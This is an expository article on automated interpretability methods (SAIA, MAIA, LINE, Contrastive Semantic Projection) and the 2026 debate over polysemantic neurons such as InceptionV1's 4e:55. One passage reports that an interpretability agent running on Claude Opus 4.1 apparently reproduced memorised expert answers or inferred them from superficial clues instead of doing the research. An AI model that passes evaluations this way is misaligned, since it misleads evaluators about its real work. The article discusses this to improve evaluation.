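The second loop therefore reduces the risk of accepting a wrong explanation too early, but it does less to catch explanations that the backbone has missed. Adding randomly chosen photographs to the check would help, because their content would not depend on the backbone or its conclusion.

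### Using the check on single neurons

SAIA's check could work on hidden neurons with few changes. Li and colleagues adapted it from tests of neuron labels, and SAIA's code still identifies its target by layer and unit number.

The main difference is that SAIA is given what the model is supposed to recognise from the start. A hidden neuron has no predefined concept, so an agent would first have to find one, as MAIA does, and then test both the concept and its details. For "dogs on grass", it would need images of dogs without grass, grass without dogs, and other things, with only the last group able to include trains.

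Another obstacle is time, since each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At three 15-minute rounds per neuron, labeling a layer of 2,048 neurons would take 64 days on one graphics card. A run of ten rounds costs about $3.

Agents can save time by investigating fewer units. *AnyBottle* builds a classifier from a small subset of 8,192 features and names only the selected ones. This left about 34 features to name for a simple ten-class task, but 447 for skin lesions.

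Even with short lists, people need to check the names. MAIA named one of *AnyBottle*'s features "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of that feature's images probably showed a chainsaw handle. SAIA's check might have caught this if the prompts had included other objects with handles.

### How to evaluate an interpretability agent

Checking an agent's answers against those of experts also has problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, co-written by three of MAIA's authors, examines these problems using an agent that studies circuits in language models. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains what each component of a known circuit does. GPT-5 then matches each explanation to one of the descriptions that human researchers published.

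On six circuits from earlier research, the agent did about as well as a one-shot version that received a fixed set of experimental results and ran no further tests. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed. The fixed set was unusually informative because it included results from experiments that changed values inside the model. The finding therefore does not contradict MAIA's dog-breed test, where the fixed evidence was only exemplars.

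*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes another language-model agent, which did improve on one-shot explanations. The agent proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with prompts designed as controls. Whether an agent is worth running probably depends on how much the fixed evidence already reveals and how well the new experiments distinguish between the remaining explanations.

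The published descriptions were not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in a test on 150 passages, the previous item received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that described this component differently could therefore lose points for a correct description.

An agent can also reach the same answer as the experts without doing the research. *Pitfalls* reports signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could infer others from superficial clues. A score based only on the final answer cannot distinguish these cases from genuine discoveries.

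The models in SAIA's benchmark were new, so an agent could not have memorised the answers, but it could still guess some of them. An agent that knows the target is a vase detector could reasonably guess "with flowers" before running any experiment. Such guesses fail on the counterfactual models and are unreliable on the colour models, where the same bus detector comes in five versions that prefer different colours. Asking the backbone to guess each dependency from the object's name alone would show how much of its score comes from experiments.

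*Pitfalls* proposes a test that does not rely on experts. If an agent labels two components as doing the same job, replacing one with the other should not change the model's behaviour much. The test also needs no published answer, which the agent could have memorised. But two components could be interchangeable even if the agent has described both wrongly, so the test is better at checking which components belong together than what they do.

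## Fixed search loops and contrasting images, 2026

MAIA and SAIA let a language model decide which experiment to run next. Two methods from 2026 limit or remove that choice. LINE runs the same short loop for every neuron, in which it names a concept, generates pictures of it and records how strongly they activate the neuron. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) chooses labels in one pass without generating images, using both the exemplars and a second set of photographs that look like them but barely activate the neuron.

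### LINE's scoreboard

Zaigrajew and colleagues built LINE from two existing models, the language model Llama 3.1 8B and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and trained neither. LINE needs the neuron's activations but not the target model's weights. It labels a neuron as follows:

1. A program runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the target model and scores each class by the neuron's activations.
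2. It puts ten class names on a scoreboard, the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. It then scores these ten again on generated images, so that every score on the board comes from the same kind of picture.
3. Llama reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
4. SDXL generates five images of the concept, with the camera angle and lighting chosen at random.
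5. The mean activation on the five images becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.
6. After ten rounds of steps 3 to 5, Llama reads the three best concepts and proposes one that sums them up. The program scores this concept too, and returns the highest-scoring concept on the board as the label.

Llama's prompt includes worked examples. In one, footballs, ladybirds, dice and dalmatians all score high, and the right answer is "polka dots". The prompt requires each new concept to relate to the highest-scoring concepts on the board. Zaigrajew and colleagues score concepts by mean activation because CoSy's two measures, AUC and MAD, need control images. AUC also often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish between two good candidates.

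The scoreboard can leave out a second kind of object that a neuron responds to, as the invented dog neuron shows. With 50 photographs per class, its 2,000 dogs would fill 40 classes and its 200 trains would fill four. Step 1 would measure a response of about 5.9 to trains, compared with an average of 0.4 for most other classes. But all 40 dog classes rank higher, so a train class would reach the scoreboard only through the random draw, with a probability of about 2 per cent. The scoreboard would then show Llama only dogs and unrelated objects, and Llama's instructions would point it towards the dogs. Reserving a few places for high-scoring classes that are unlike the leaders would keep the evidence for trains, with almost no extra computation.

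### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

One published run is for a neuron near the output of a ResNet-50 trained on the Places365 dataset to classify scenes. The table lists the three best starting concepts and all of Llama's proposals.

| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
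| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 3, Llama grouped pool tables, dumbbells and barbells as exercise equipment that involves weights, and proposed "weightlifting". No later proposal reached half its score. Three of the ten rounds were wasted on repeating starting concepts, which also included "parallel bars", because the prompt forbids only Llama's own earlier proposals. Other low scores may be due more to the pictures than to the concepts. "Weighted axis" is hard to draw, and a prompt for "iron" could produce a picture of a clothes iron.

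The summary step did not help here. Llama wrote that weightlifting and pool tables both involve physical activity with a table, which is wrong about weightlifting. The paper's introduction gives "physical exercise" as an example of a broader concept that a summary might add. This run produced "table-based exercise" instead, and the label stayed "weightlifting".

That label doesn't explain the pool tables, which scored 0.88, far higher than unrelated starting concepts such as "beer glass" at 0.19. Since the classifier recognises scenes, the neuron might respond to something common to gyms and games rooms. An agent with MAIA's tools could have tested a pool table outdoors or a barbell on a lawn. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the run focused on the best-scoring direction and neglected others that the neuron might respond to.

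Another ResNet-50 neuron, this time in an ImageNet classifier, got the label "geyser" with a score of 3.77. "Oxygen mask" came second with 2.90. Only 1 per cent of photographs activate this neuron above 2.23, so both scores are high. The label names only one of these concepts, but the scoreboard shows both, so Zaigrajew and colleagues advise auditors to report the whole scoreboard.

### Results on CoSy

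Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of six models. In each cell, the first number is CoSy's AUC, which compares activations on generated images with those on control photographs. The second is the correlation, across real photographs, between the neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the photograph matches the label.

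| Target model | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
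| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |

LINE has the highest AUC on every model. It also has the highest MAD, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect on the Places365 version of ResNet-18 could be due to chance.

Part of LINE's lead depends on which words the other methods could use. Kopf and colleagues had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the word lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, while Zaigrajew and colleagues used each method's default list. On the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 in the earlier study and 0.87 in the later one, and INVERT scored 0.96 and 0.88. The two studies sampled different neurons, so the word lists may not account for the whole drop. LINE scored 0.97, only 0.01 or 0.02 above the earlier figures. LINE starts from ImageNet's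 class names, so a fairer comparison would let CLIP-Dissect use them too.

The loop, in which Llama proposes concepts, accounts for less than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. The full method averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.90 for a version of LINE that stops after step 2 and returns the best starting concept.

Llama proposed the final label for 25 per cent of neurons on average, and for up to 44 per cent in one model. The other labels are ImageNet class names. With the starting list cut to a random tenth of the classes, Llama supplied up to 58 per cent of the labels, and AUC fell by at most 0.06. MAD fell more sharply, from 5.63 to 3.74 on the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, where AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

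Running 20 rounds instead of 10 still produced better concepts. In two Places365 classifiers, scores rose quickly over the first five or six rounds, more slowly until about the fifteenth, and hardly at all after that. The summary step found the final label for about 4 per cent of the neurons.

### Activating pictures and accurate labels

LINE searches for the concept whose generated images activate the neuron most, and CoSy gives high scores to labels whose generated images activate the neuron strongly. LINE therefore optimises something very close to what CoSy measures. Both also use the same image generator by default.

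Zaigrajew and colleagues recognised the problem and checked it in two ways. First, they switched LINE's generator to FLUX.1-dev and left CoSy unchanged. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods, so the shared generator explains only a little of the lead. But this test didn't remove the shared objective.

The second check, the correlation with SigLIP's judgements, uses no generated images and is more informative. The paper prints these correlations in units of 0.1, so a printed 0.81 means 0.081. All of them are small, and even LINE's best average, 0.081, corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation (0.081² = 0.0066).

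LINE has the highest average correlation over the six models, 0.047, followed by DnD with 0.041. That order depends on the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, where a bug in DnD's cropping code affects its results. On the four convolutional models, DnD averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056, and DnD scores highest in both Places365 rows. Based on DnD's results on convolutional models, Zaigrajew and colleagues don't expect a corrected version to catch up with LINE. This is reasonable for AUC, but DnD's average correlation on those models is already slightly higher than LINE's.

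DnD may do better on correlation because its labels are broader. One was "various perched creatures", which Zaigrajew and colleagues blame on the method's use of cropped images. Pictures generated from such a phrase will activate a neuron less than pictures of the one bird that activates it most. But across a whole dataset, the broad phrase could match more of the photographs that activate the neuron.

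The loop barely improves correlation. The version without it averages 0.045, almost the same as the full method, and does better on three of the six models. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to scoring concepts by mean activation, and suggest a score tuned to correlation might produce more useful labels.

They also found that joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the average correlation to 0.072 and improved the result on every model. They did not make this the standard output because the joined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms. The improvement still indicates that the runners-up contain information about the neuron that the top concept leaves out.

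Some labels from a separate experiment look like artefacts of the search. The experiment used features that an ImageNet classifier relies on to recognise particular classes, including five that correspond to the daisy itself in photographs of daisies. LINE labelled these five "sulphur-crested cockatoo", "ground beetle", "spiny", "daisy" and "tick spider". DEXTER, a method that adjusts text prompts using the target model's gradients, gave "daisy" or "flower" for all five. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the two methods as strongly aligned on classes like this one, but they agree on one of these five features. The generated image of a beetle may well include a flower, but Llama could not take that into account because it receives the names and scores of concepts without the pictures.

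The same problem affects the early layers. LINE is the only one of the four methods whose average AUC stays above 0.8 in every layer tested. But the label "lemon" could get a high AUC for a neuron that detects yellow, so a high score is weak evidence that the label names the right property.

### Removing the labelled object

For the removal test, the researchers took Places365 photographs that strongly activated a neuron and used an image-editing model called Qwen-Image-Edit to remove objects from them. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. A third neuron responded less when a barometer was removed.

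These examples are good evidence for the neurons concerned. The paper doesn't give an average over many neurons, and its appendix shows failed edits, including some that left the object in place. For one neuron, five of six edits lowered the activation and the sixth raised it. The edited images also sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation even if the object hadn't changed. The researchers noticed this when they tried the test on more images, and they say the edits need checking by hand.

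A control edit would strengthen the test. If removing a house the same size as the train left the activation unchanged, neither the editing model nor the resolution could explain the drop.

### Look-alikes that do not activate the neuron

Removing an object from an exemplar creates a picture that differs from it in one respect. Searching the dataset for a photograph that resembles the exemplar but doesn't activate the neuron gives a similar contrast and takes less computation. FALCON used such contrasting images in 2023 to delete words from its labels, but only for some neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses them for any neuron, both to write candidate labels and to choose among them.

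For each exemplar, their program compares CLIP's embeddings (lists of numbers) for all the images and picks the most similar image whose activation is below the neuron's mean. For the invented dog neuron, the look-alike for a dog on grass might be a sheep on grass or an empty lawn.

In the first stage, a VLM receives nine exemplars in one grid and their nine look-alikes in another. It is prompted to name three concepts that appear in every image of the first grid and are missing from the second. Bouanani and colleagues tested this on 200 features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each feature produces a number for each image, so it can be labelled like a neuron.

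Labels were more varied when the VLM also saw look-alikes. An average of 529 out of 600 were distinct, compared with 390 when it saw only exemplars. Labels written with look-alikes also predicted activations on real photographs better for all but one of the VLMs tested. The biggest gain, 18 per cent, was for one of the largest models. In one example, the exemplars showed women in various settings, and the VLM's labels described human activities. When it was also shown look-alikes, most of them of men, its labels were about women.

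### Subtracting what the two sets share

The second stage, CSP proper, chooses a label from a list by comparing embeddings. It extends an earlier method, SemanticLens, which averages the embeddings of a neuron's exemplars and picks the text closest to the average. CSP first removes from each exemplar whatever it shares with its look-alike:

*v* = *p* − γ(*p* · *c*)*c*

Here *p* is the exemplar's embedding and *c* the look-alike's, both scaled to length 1. The product *p* · *c* measures their similarity, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The program adds up the results for all exemplars, giving more weight to those with higher activations, and picks the label whose embedding best matches the total.

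In a simplified case, an embedding has two numbers, the first for "dog" and the second for "grass". A photograph of a dog on a large lawn has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and its look-alike, an empty lawn, has (0, 1). Their similarity is 0.8.

| γ | Adjusted embedding | Score for "dog" | Score for "grass" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | grass |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | dog |
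| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | dog |

For example, one feature's exemplars nearly all show spiders in webs. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The look-alikes showed insects and spiders without webs, and CSP chose "spider web", which activates the feature much more strongly. The new label is probably right, because one of the five highest-ranked exemplars shows a web with no spider.

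The method does not address the dog neuron's response to trains. Trains activate the neuron at 5.9, compared with a mean of about 0.7 over the whole dataset. This activation is too weak for exemplars and too strong for look-alikes, so neither set can include a train.

The main risk is removing too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the look-alikes were other animals from the same habitat. At full strength, CSP removed most of the animal-related information and chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ reduced to 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

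### How much the look-alikes add

Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three other ways of choosing a label, using two convolutional classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. From each, they took the 200 neurons or features with the highest mean activation. The possible labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. In some tests, they added labels a VLM wrote from either exemplars alone or exemplars and look-alikes.

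The first number in each table cell is the mean activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of the neuron's highest activation on the dataset. The second is the correlation with SigLIP's judgements on photographs. Both are averages over the four target models, and CSP is at full strength.

| Method | Class names only | With labels from exemplars | With labels from exemplars and look-alikes |
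|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 / 0.233 | 38.6 / 0.247 | 39.6 / 0.248 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 / 0.237 | 41.5 / 0.248 | 42.5 / 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 / 0.276 | 40.2 / 0.284 | 40.1 / 0.283 |
| CSP | 40.9 / 0.242 | 43.9 / 0.253 | 45.1 / 0.257 |

CSP's labels produce the highest activations with every list. CSP scores about 5 percentage points higher than SemanticLens because of the subtraction, since the score on ResNet-50 rises steadily as γ goes from 0 to 1. The new candidate labels add about 4 more points, but about 3 of these come from labels the VLM wrote without look-alikes, so contrasting images help more with choosing a label than with writing one.

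The method of subtraction also matters. On ResNet-50, scoring each label by its match with the exemplars minus its match with the look-alikes reached 29.6 per cent, compared with 28.2 for SemanticLens and 34.4 for CSP. Bouanani and colleagues treat this scoring method as a softer version of FALCON.

CSP's correlation scores are only slightly better than those of SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect. Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activations, scores higher than all three throughout. LINE similarly shows a large gain on generated images and a small one on photographs. Look-alikes encourage narrow labels, which do well on generated images, but CSP's correlation did not fall, so its labels can't simply have become too narrow.

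The correlations here are several times larger than LINE's, but they don't show that CSP is the better method, because scores can be compared safely only within each study. The same method, CLIP-Dissect, averages 0.21 on ResNet-50 in this study and 0.03 in LINE's. The two teams chose their neurons differently, and Bouanani and colleagues also transformed SigLIP's similarities before calculating the correlation.

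### Skin lesions

Medical images are harder because they closely resemble one another. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features from a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, using a dataset of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. The VLMs from the earlier experiments tended to write generic labels for these images, so they used GPT-5.2. They had no suitable image generator, so they could measure only correlation, for which they used a dermatology VLM instead of SigLIP.

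| Method | Eight diagnoses only | With labels from exemplars | With labels from exemplars and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

At full strength, CSP did worst of all when it had only the eight diagnoses to choose from. The average similarity between exemplars and look-alikes was 0.96. For a pair that similar, the full subtraction shrinks the exemplar's embedding from length 1 to 0.28, so small accidental differences between the two photographs can decide the label. At half strength, the remaining length is 0.56, and CSP gave the best result in the table.

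That result leads CLIP-Dissect's by 0.024, which is about the standard error of either figure, so 64 features are too few to rank the two methods. Every method improved when it could choose from labels written with look-alikes, although CLIP-Dissect did barely better than it did with labels written from exemplars alone.

Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the photographs. The look-alikes had been taken with the same technique, so it could not explain the difference in activation, and CSP's label was "longitudinal nail streaks". No dermatologist judged the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say that experts would have to before anyone relied on them.

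It is also unclear how to choose γ for a new dataset. The best setting was 0.5 for skin lesions, 0.9 for one of the autoencoders and 1 for ResNet-50. A small dataset may also contain no good look-alikes, and CLIP's embeddings can fail to capture the difference that affects the neuron's activation.

### Contrasting whole sets of inputs

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) contrasted sets of questions instead of single images. They studied language models extended to take images, and looked for features that were active more often on one kind of question about an image, such as where objects are, than on questions in general. A feature could pass this test by responding to words such as "left" in the question, so the researchers then replaced the questions with neutral ones and kept only the features that remained active.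 They kept about 60 per cent of the candidates for spatial reasoning.

They then removed each feature's direction from the model during processing. For the strongest spatial features, accuracy on related questions fell by 6 to 31 per cent, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 per cent. The related questions came from the examples that activated each feature most, so the drop on spatial questions in general is probably smaller. The experiment tests whether the model uses a feature, which LINE and CSP do not test.

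### Free agents and fixed loops

A fixed loop is not necessarily faster than an agent. LINE takes 6 to 9 minutes per neuron on data-centre graphics processors, and image generation takes up 88 per cent of that time. At the rate measured for the last layer of ResNet-50, labelling all 2,048 neurons in that layer would take 12 days on one processor. DnD would need about a day for a layer of that size, and SAIA about two months. These figures come from different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences are informative. LINE's clearer advantage is that it runs on open models, which avoids the fees for MAIA's proprietary backbone.

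Reusing images could make LINE faster. The program fixes the random seed, so SDXL always produces the same five pictures for the same concept. Storing the pictures for all 1,000 class names would cut the number of images needed for the layer from 215,000 to about 118,000. CSP should need even less computation, since it chooses labels from embeddings that a program can compute once and use for every neuron.

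LINE is also easier to check than MAIA and OpenMAIA, whose workflows Zaigrajew and colleagues call complex and less interpretable. Every LINE run produces the same kind of record, a list of concepts with their scores, pictures and Llama's reasons. A reader of the weightlifting run can spot the repeated rounds, the badly drawn concepts and the unexplained pool tables within a minute. MAIA runs different experiments on each neuron, so its runs are hard to compare.

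LINE always completes ten rounds and averages over five pictures per concept, so it can't stop after a single strongly activating picture, as MAIA sometimes did. But it also takes as long on an obvious neuron as on a puzzling one.

Agents can try a wider range of hypotheses and tests than LINE, which tests neurons only with generated photographs of things that can be described in three words. LINE's loop can't replace the dog in a picture while keeping the lawn, or follow up on an odd result by varying it. It also works only if Llama can supply the right word and SDXL can draw it, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to fail in fields such as medical and satellite imaging. They think LINE missed a feature that responds to graduation clothes because none of ImageNet's classes gave it a useful starting point.

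Giving an agent freedom is worthwhile only if the agent uses it well. FIND's agents did poorly when they had to guess where to start, whereas LINE measures all 1,000 classes before it narrows the search. An agent that started with those measurements could use its tools to investigate the surprising classes, such as the pool tables or the trains.

It is unknown whether this would beat either approach alone, because Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include MAIA or OpenMAIA in their comparison. A useful test would give an agent and LINE the same neurons and the same number of generated images, then score both sets of labels on photographs that neither system had used.

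## Neurons that seem to mix concepts, and models of monkey neurons, 2026

LINE labelled one neuron "weightlifting", although pool tables also activated it strongly. Either the label is incomplete, or weightlifting and pool tables share something that nobody has named. Researchers face the same question about the best-known polysemantic neuron in a vision model, and one of the people who first described that neuron changed his mind in October 2026. Earlier that year, another team wrote short labels for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and tested the labels on computer models of those neurons.

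### Cats, cars and V shapes

The neuron, 4e:55, is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the classifier also called GoogLeNet. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020 as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they rarely occur together. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing this theory with the observation it is meant to explain. A neuron can also look polysemantic because it tracks a single thing the observer has no word for. A comment on the post compares this to entropy. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a reading rise both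 when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and conclude that it measured two unrelated things.

Cammarata offers an explanation of this kind for 4e:55 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and published the essay on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis. The new label came from him, not from an agent. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spending a few seconds asking what one thing they might show. He decided it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

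Other images fit this reading. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

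The pool table and the train are the best evidence, because the label "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect a response to either. The pool table, for instance, is stronger evidence if Cammarata predicted that its corner would activate the neuron and then tested it, because the prediction could have failed. If he found the pool table among the images that activate the neuron and then noticed its corner, it is just one more example for the alternative label to fit.

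Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics reports that the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This is more cautious than the passage thezvi quotes, in which Cammarata wrote that it was not a cat and car neuron at all. If the neuron responds to any V, a drawing of two lines should activate it about as well as a cat's face does. If it detects cats and cars through the V, the rest of the face or car may matter too. Either version also has to account for the cat legs in the 2020 description.

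### A common cause or a stretched label

People are good at finding connections between unrelated things. Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 neuron responds to snow and, more weakly, to dog-like animals, and it is easy to connect the two through sled dogs. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and explains that all of them are manufactured in Italy. If the neuron were real, that explanation might be right, or the items might fit it only because Italy makes many things. Testing the neuron on other Italian exports and on similar goods from France would help to decide.

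The same test works for the invented neuron from earlier sections, which responds to dogs and more weakly to trains. Suppose somebody proposes the label "long noses" because dogs and trains both have them. This label fits greyhounds and express trains, and it is shorter than "dog or train". The two labels predict different responses to dogs and trains without long noses, and to other things with long noses.

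| Test images (invented data) | If "long noses" is right | If "dog or train" is right | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhounds | high | high | 8.1 |
| Pugs | low | high | 7.9 |
| Trains with pointed fronts | high | high | 5.9 |
| Trains with flat fronts | low | high | 5.8 |
| Anteaters | high | low | 0.6 |
| Control images | low | low | 0.4 |

Here the tidy label fails. Pugs activate the neuron as much as greyhounds do, and anteaters barely activate it.

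For 4e:55, the pool table, the train and the flames are the equivalents of the anteaters, since they have the proposed feature, a V, without the original objects. Unlike the anteaters, they support the proposed explanation. The equivalents of pugs and flat-fronted trains would be cats and cars with no visible V, such as a cat curled up with its face hidden or a car seen from the side. If these activate the neuron strongly, the V is at most part of the explanation. An editing model could also round off the front of a car while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

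Whoever decides which pictures contain a V should also not know the activations. Many people would call a dobermann's narrow head and upright ears pointed, so the picture could have counted as support for the label if the neuron had fired on it. Because the neuron did not fire, the picture counts as a shape that the label excludes. Asking people or a VLM to mark the Vs before anyone looks at the activations would keep the activations from influencing the marks. Researchers could also use the marks to calculate how well the V predicts the activation over a whole dataset, and compare it with "cats or cars" by the same measure.

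Cammarata's essay also contains a case where the common cause is easy to check. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses encoded in Base64 and on some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. Unlike the label "V shape", this one is supported by decoding rules that don't depend on the neuron, so there is little room to stretch the label to fit.

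An agent could make the same mistake as a person and explain it more fluently. One way to measure this would be to run the agent on either-or synthetic neurons like those in MAIA's tests, where any single shared property it reports is wrong by construction. Another is to give it the exemplars of random mixtures of neurons. If it finds one clear meaning in the mixtures about as often as in real neurons, its success on real neurons is weak evidence about what they represent.

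### How much of a network is legible

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are understandable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. When he and others first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with architectural improvements that later researchers devised to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in these versions are easy to interpret.

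Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a more direct test of the theory. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons, small networks should mix more. He found that neurons in the small networks covered broader categories instead. In a small network, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

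These results count against superposition as a general rule, but they don't show what an existing model's neurons do. Anyone auditing an older classifier has to work with the neurons it has. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. He concluded that they had spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. He also withdrew a second piece of evidence from the 2020 paper, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he has never seen another such circuit.

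He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Because the first and last meanings have no visible property in common, a label for this neuron would need to list its meanings, just as it would if they were unrelated. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That may describe well how the network learned, but an agent that reported only the first meaning would still mispredict the neuron's activation on "do it yourself".

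V-shape neurons differ in that a single property might replace the list. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, labels made of nouns will miss what these neurons have in common. He suggests asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, an instruction that would be easy to add to an agent's prompt. LINE's three-word limit would allow such a label, but its search starts with ImageNet's class names, which are all nouns.

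### The dispute over "one meaning"

The figures that drew the most attention come from language models. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, found that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. His project at OpenAI in 2023 had counted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons as interpretable.

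With 500 neurons, sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. A change of criterion might explain much of it. The older project scored each explanation by how well it predicted activations, which is a much stricter test than whether a neuron has one main meaning. thezvi makes a similar point about the larger jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also compares two different models.

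Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata partly concedes the point in a note to the essay, writing that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. He gave a single number because early readers felt lost without one, but he considers why things share a neuron more important than the count.

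Nanda's other objection would apply even with a stricter definition. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, even where part of its behaviour makes sense. A neuron for pointed objects might have an entirely different role when it fires together with another neuron. Testing 4e:55 on isolated pictures of Vs would not reveal such a role.

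Others doubt how broadly the findings apply. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

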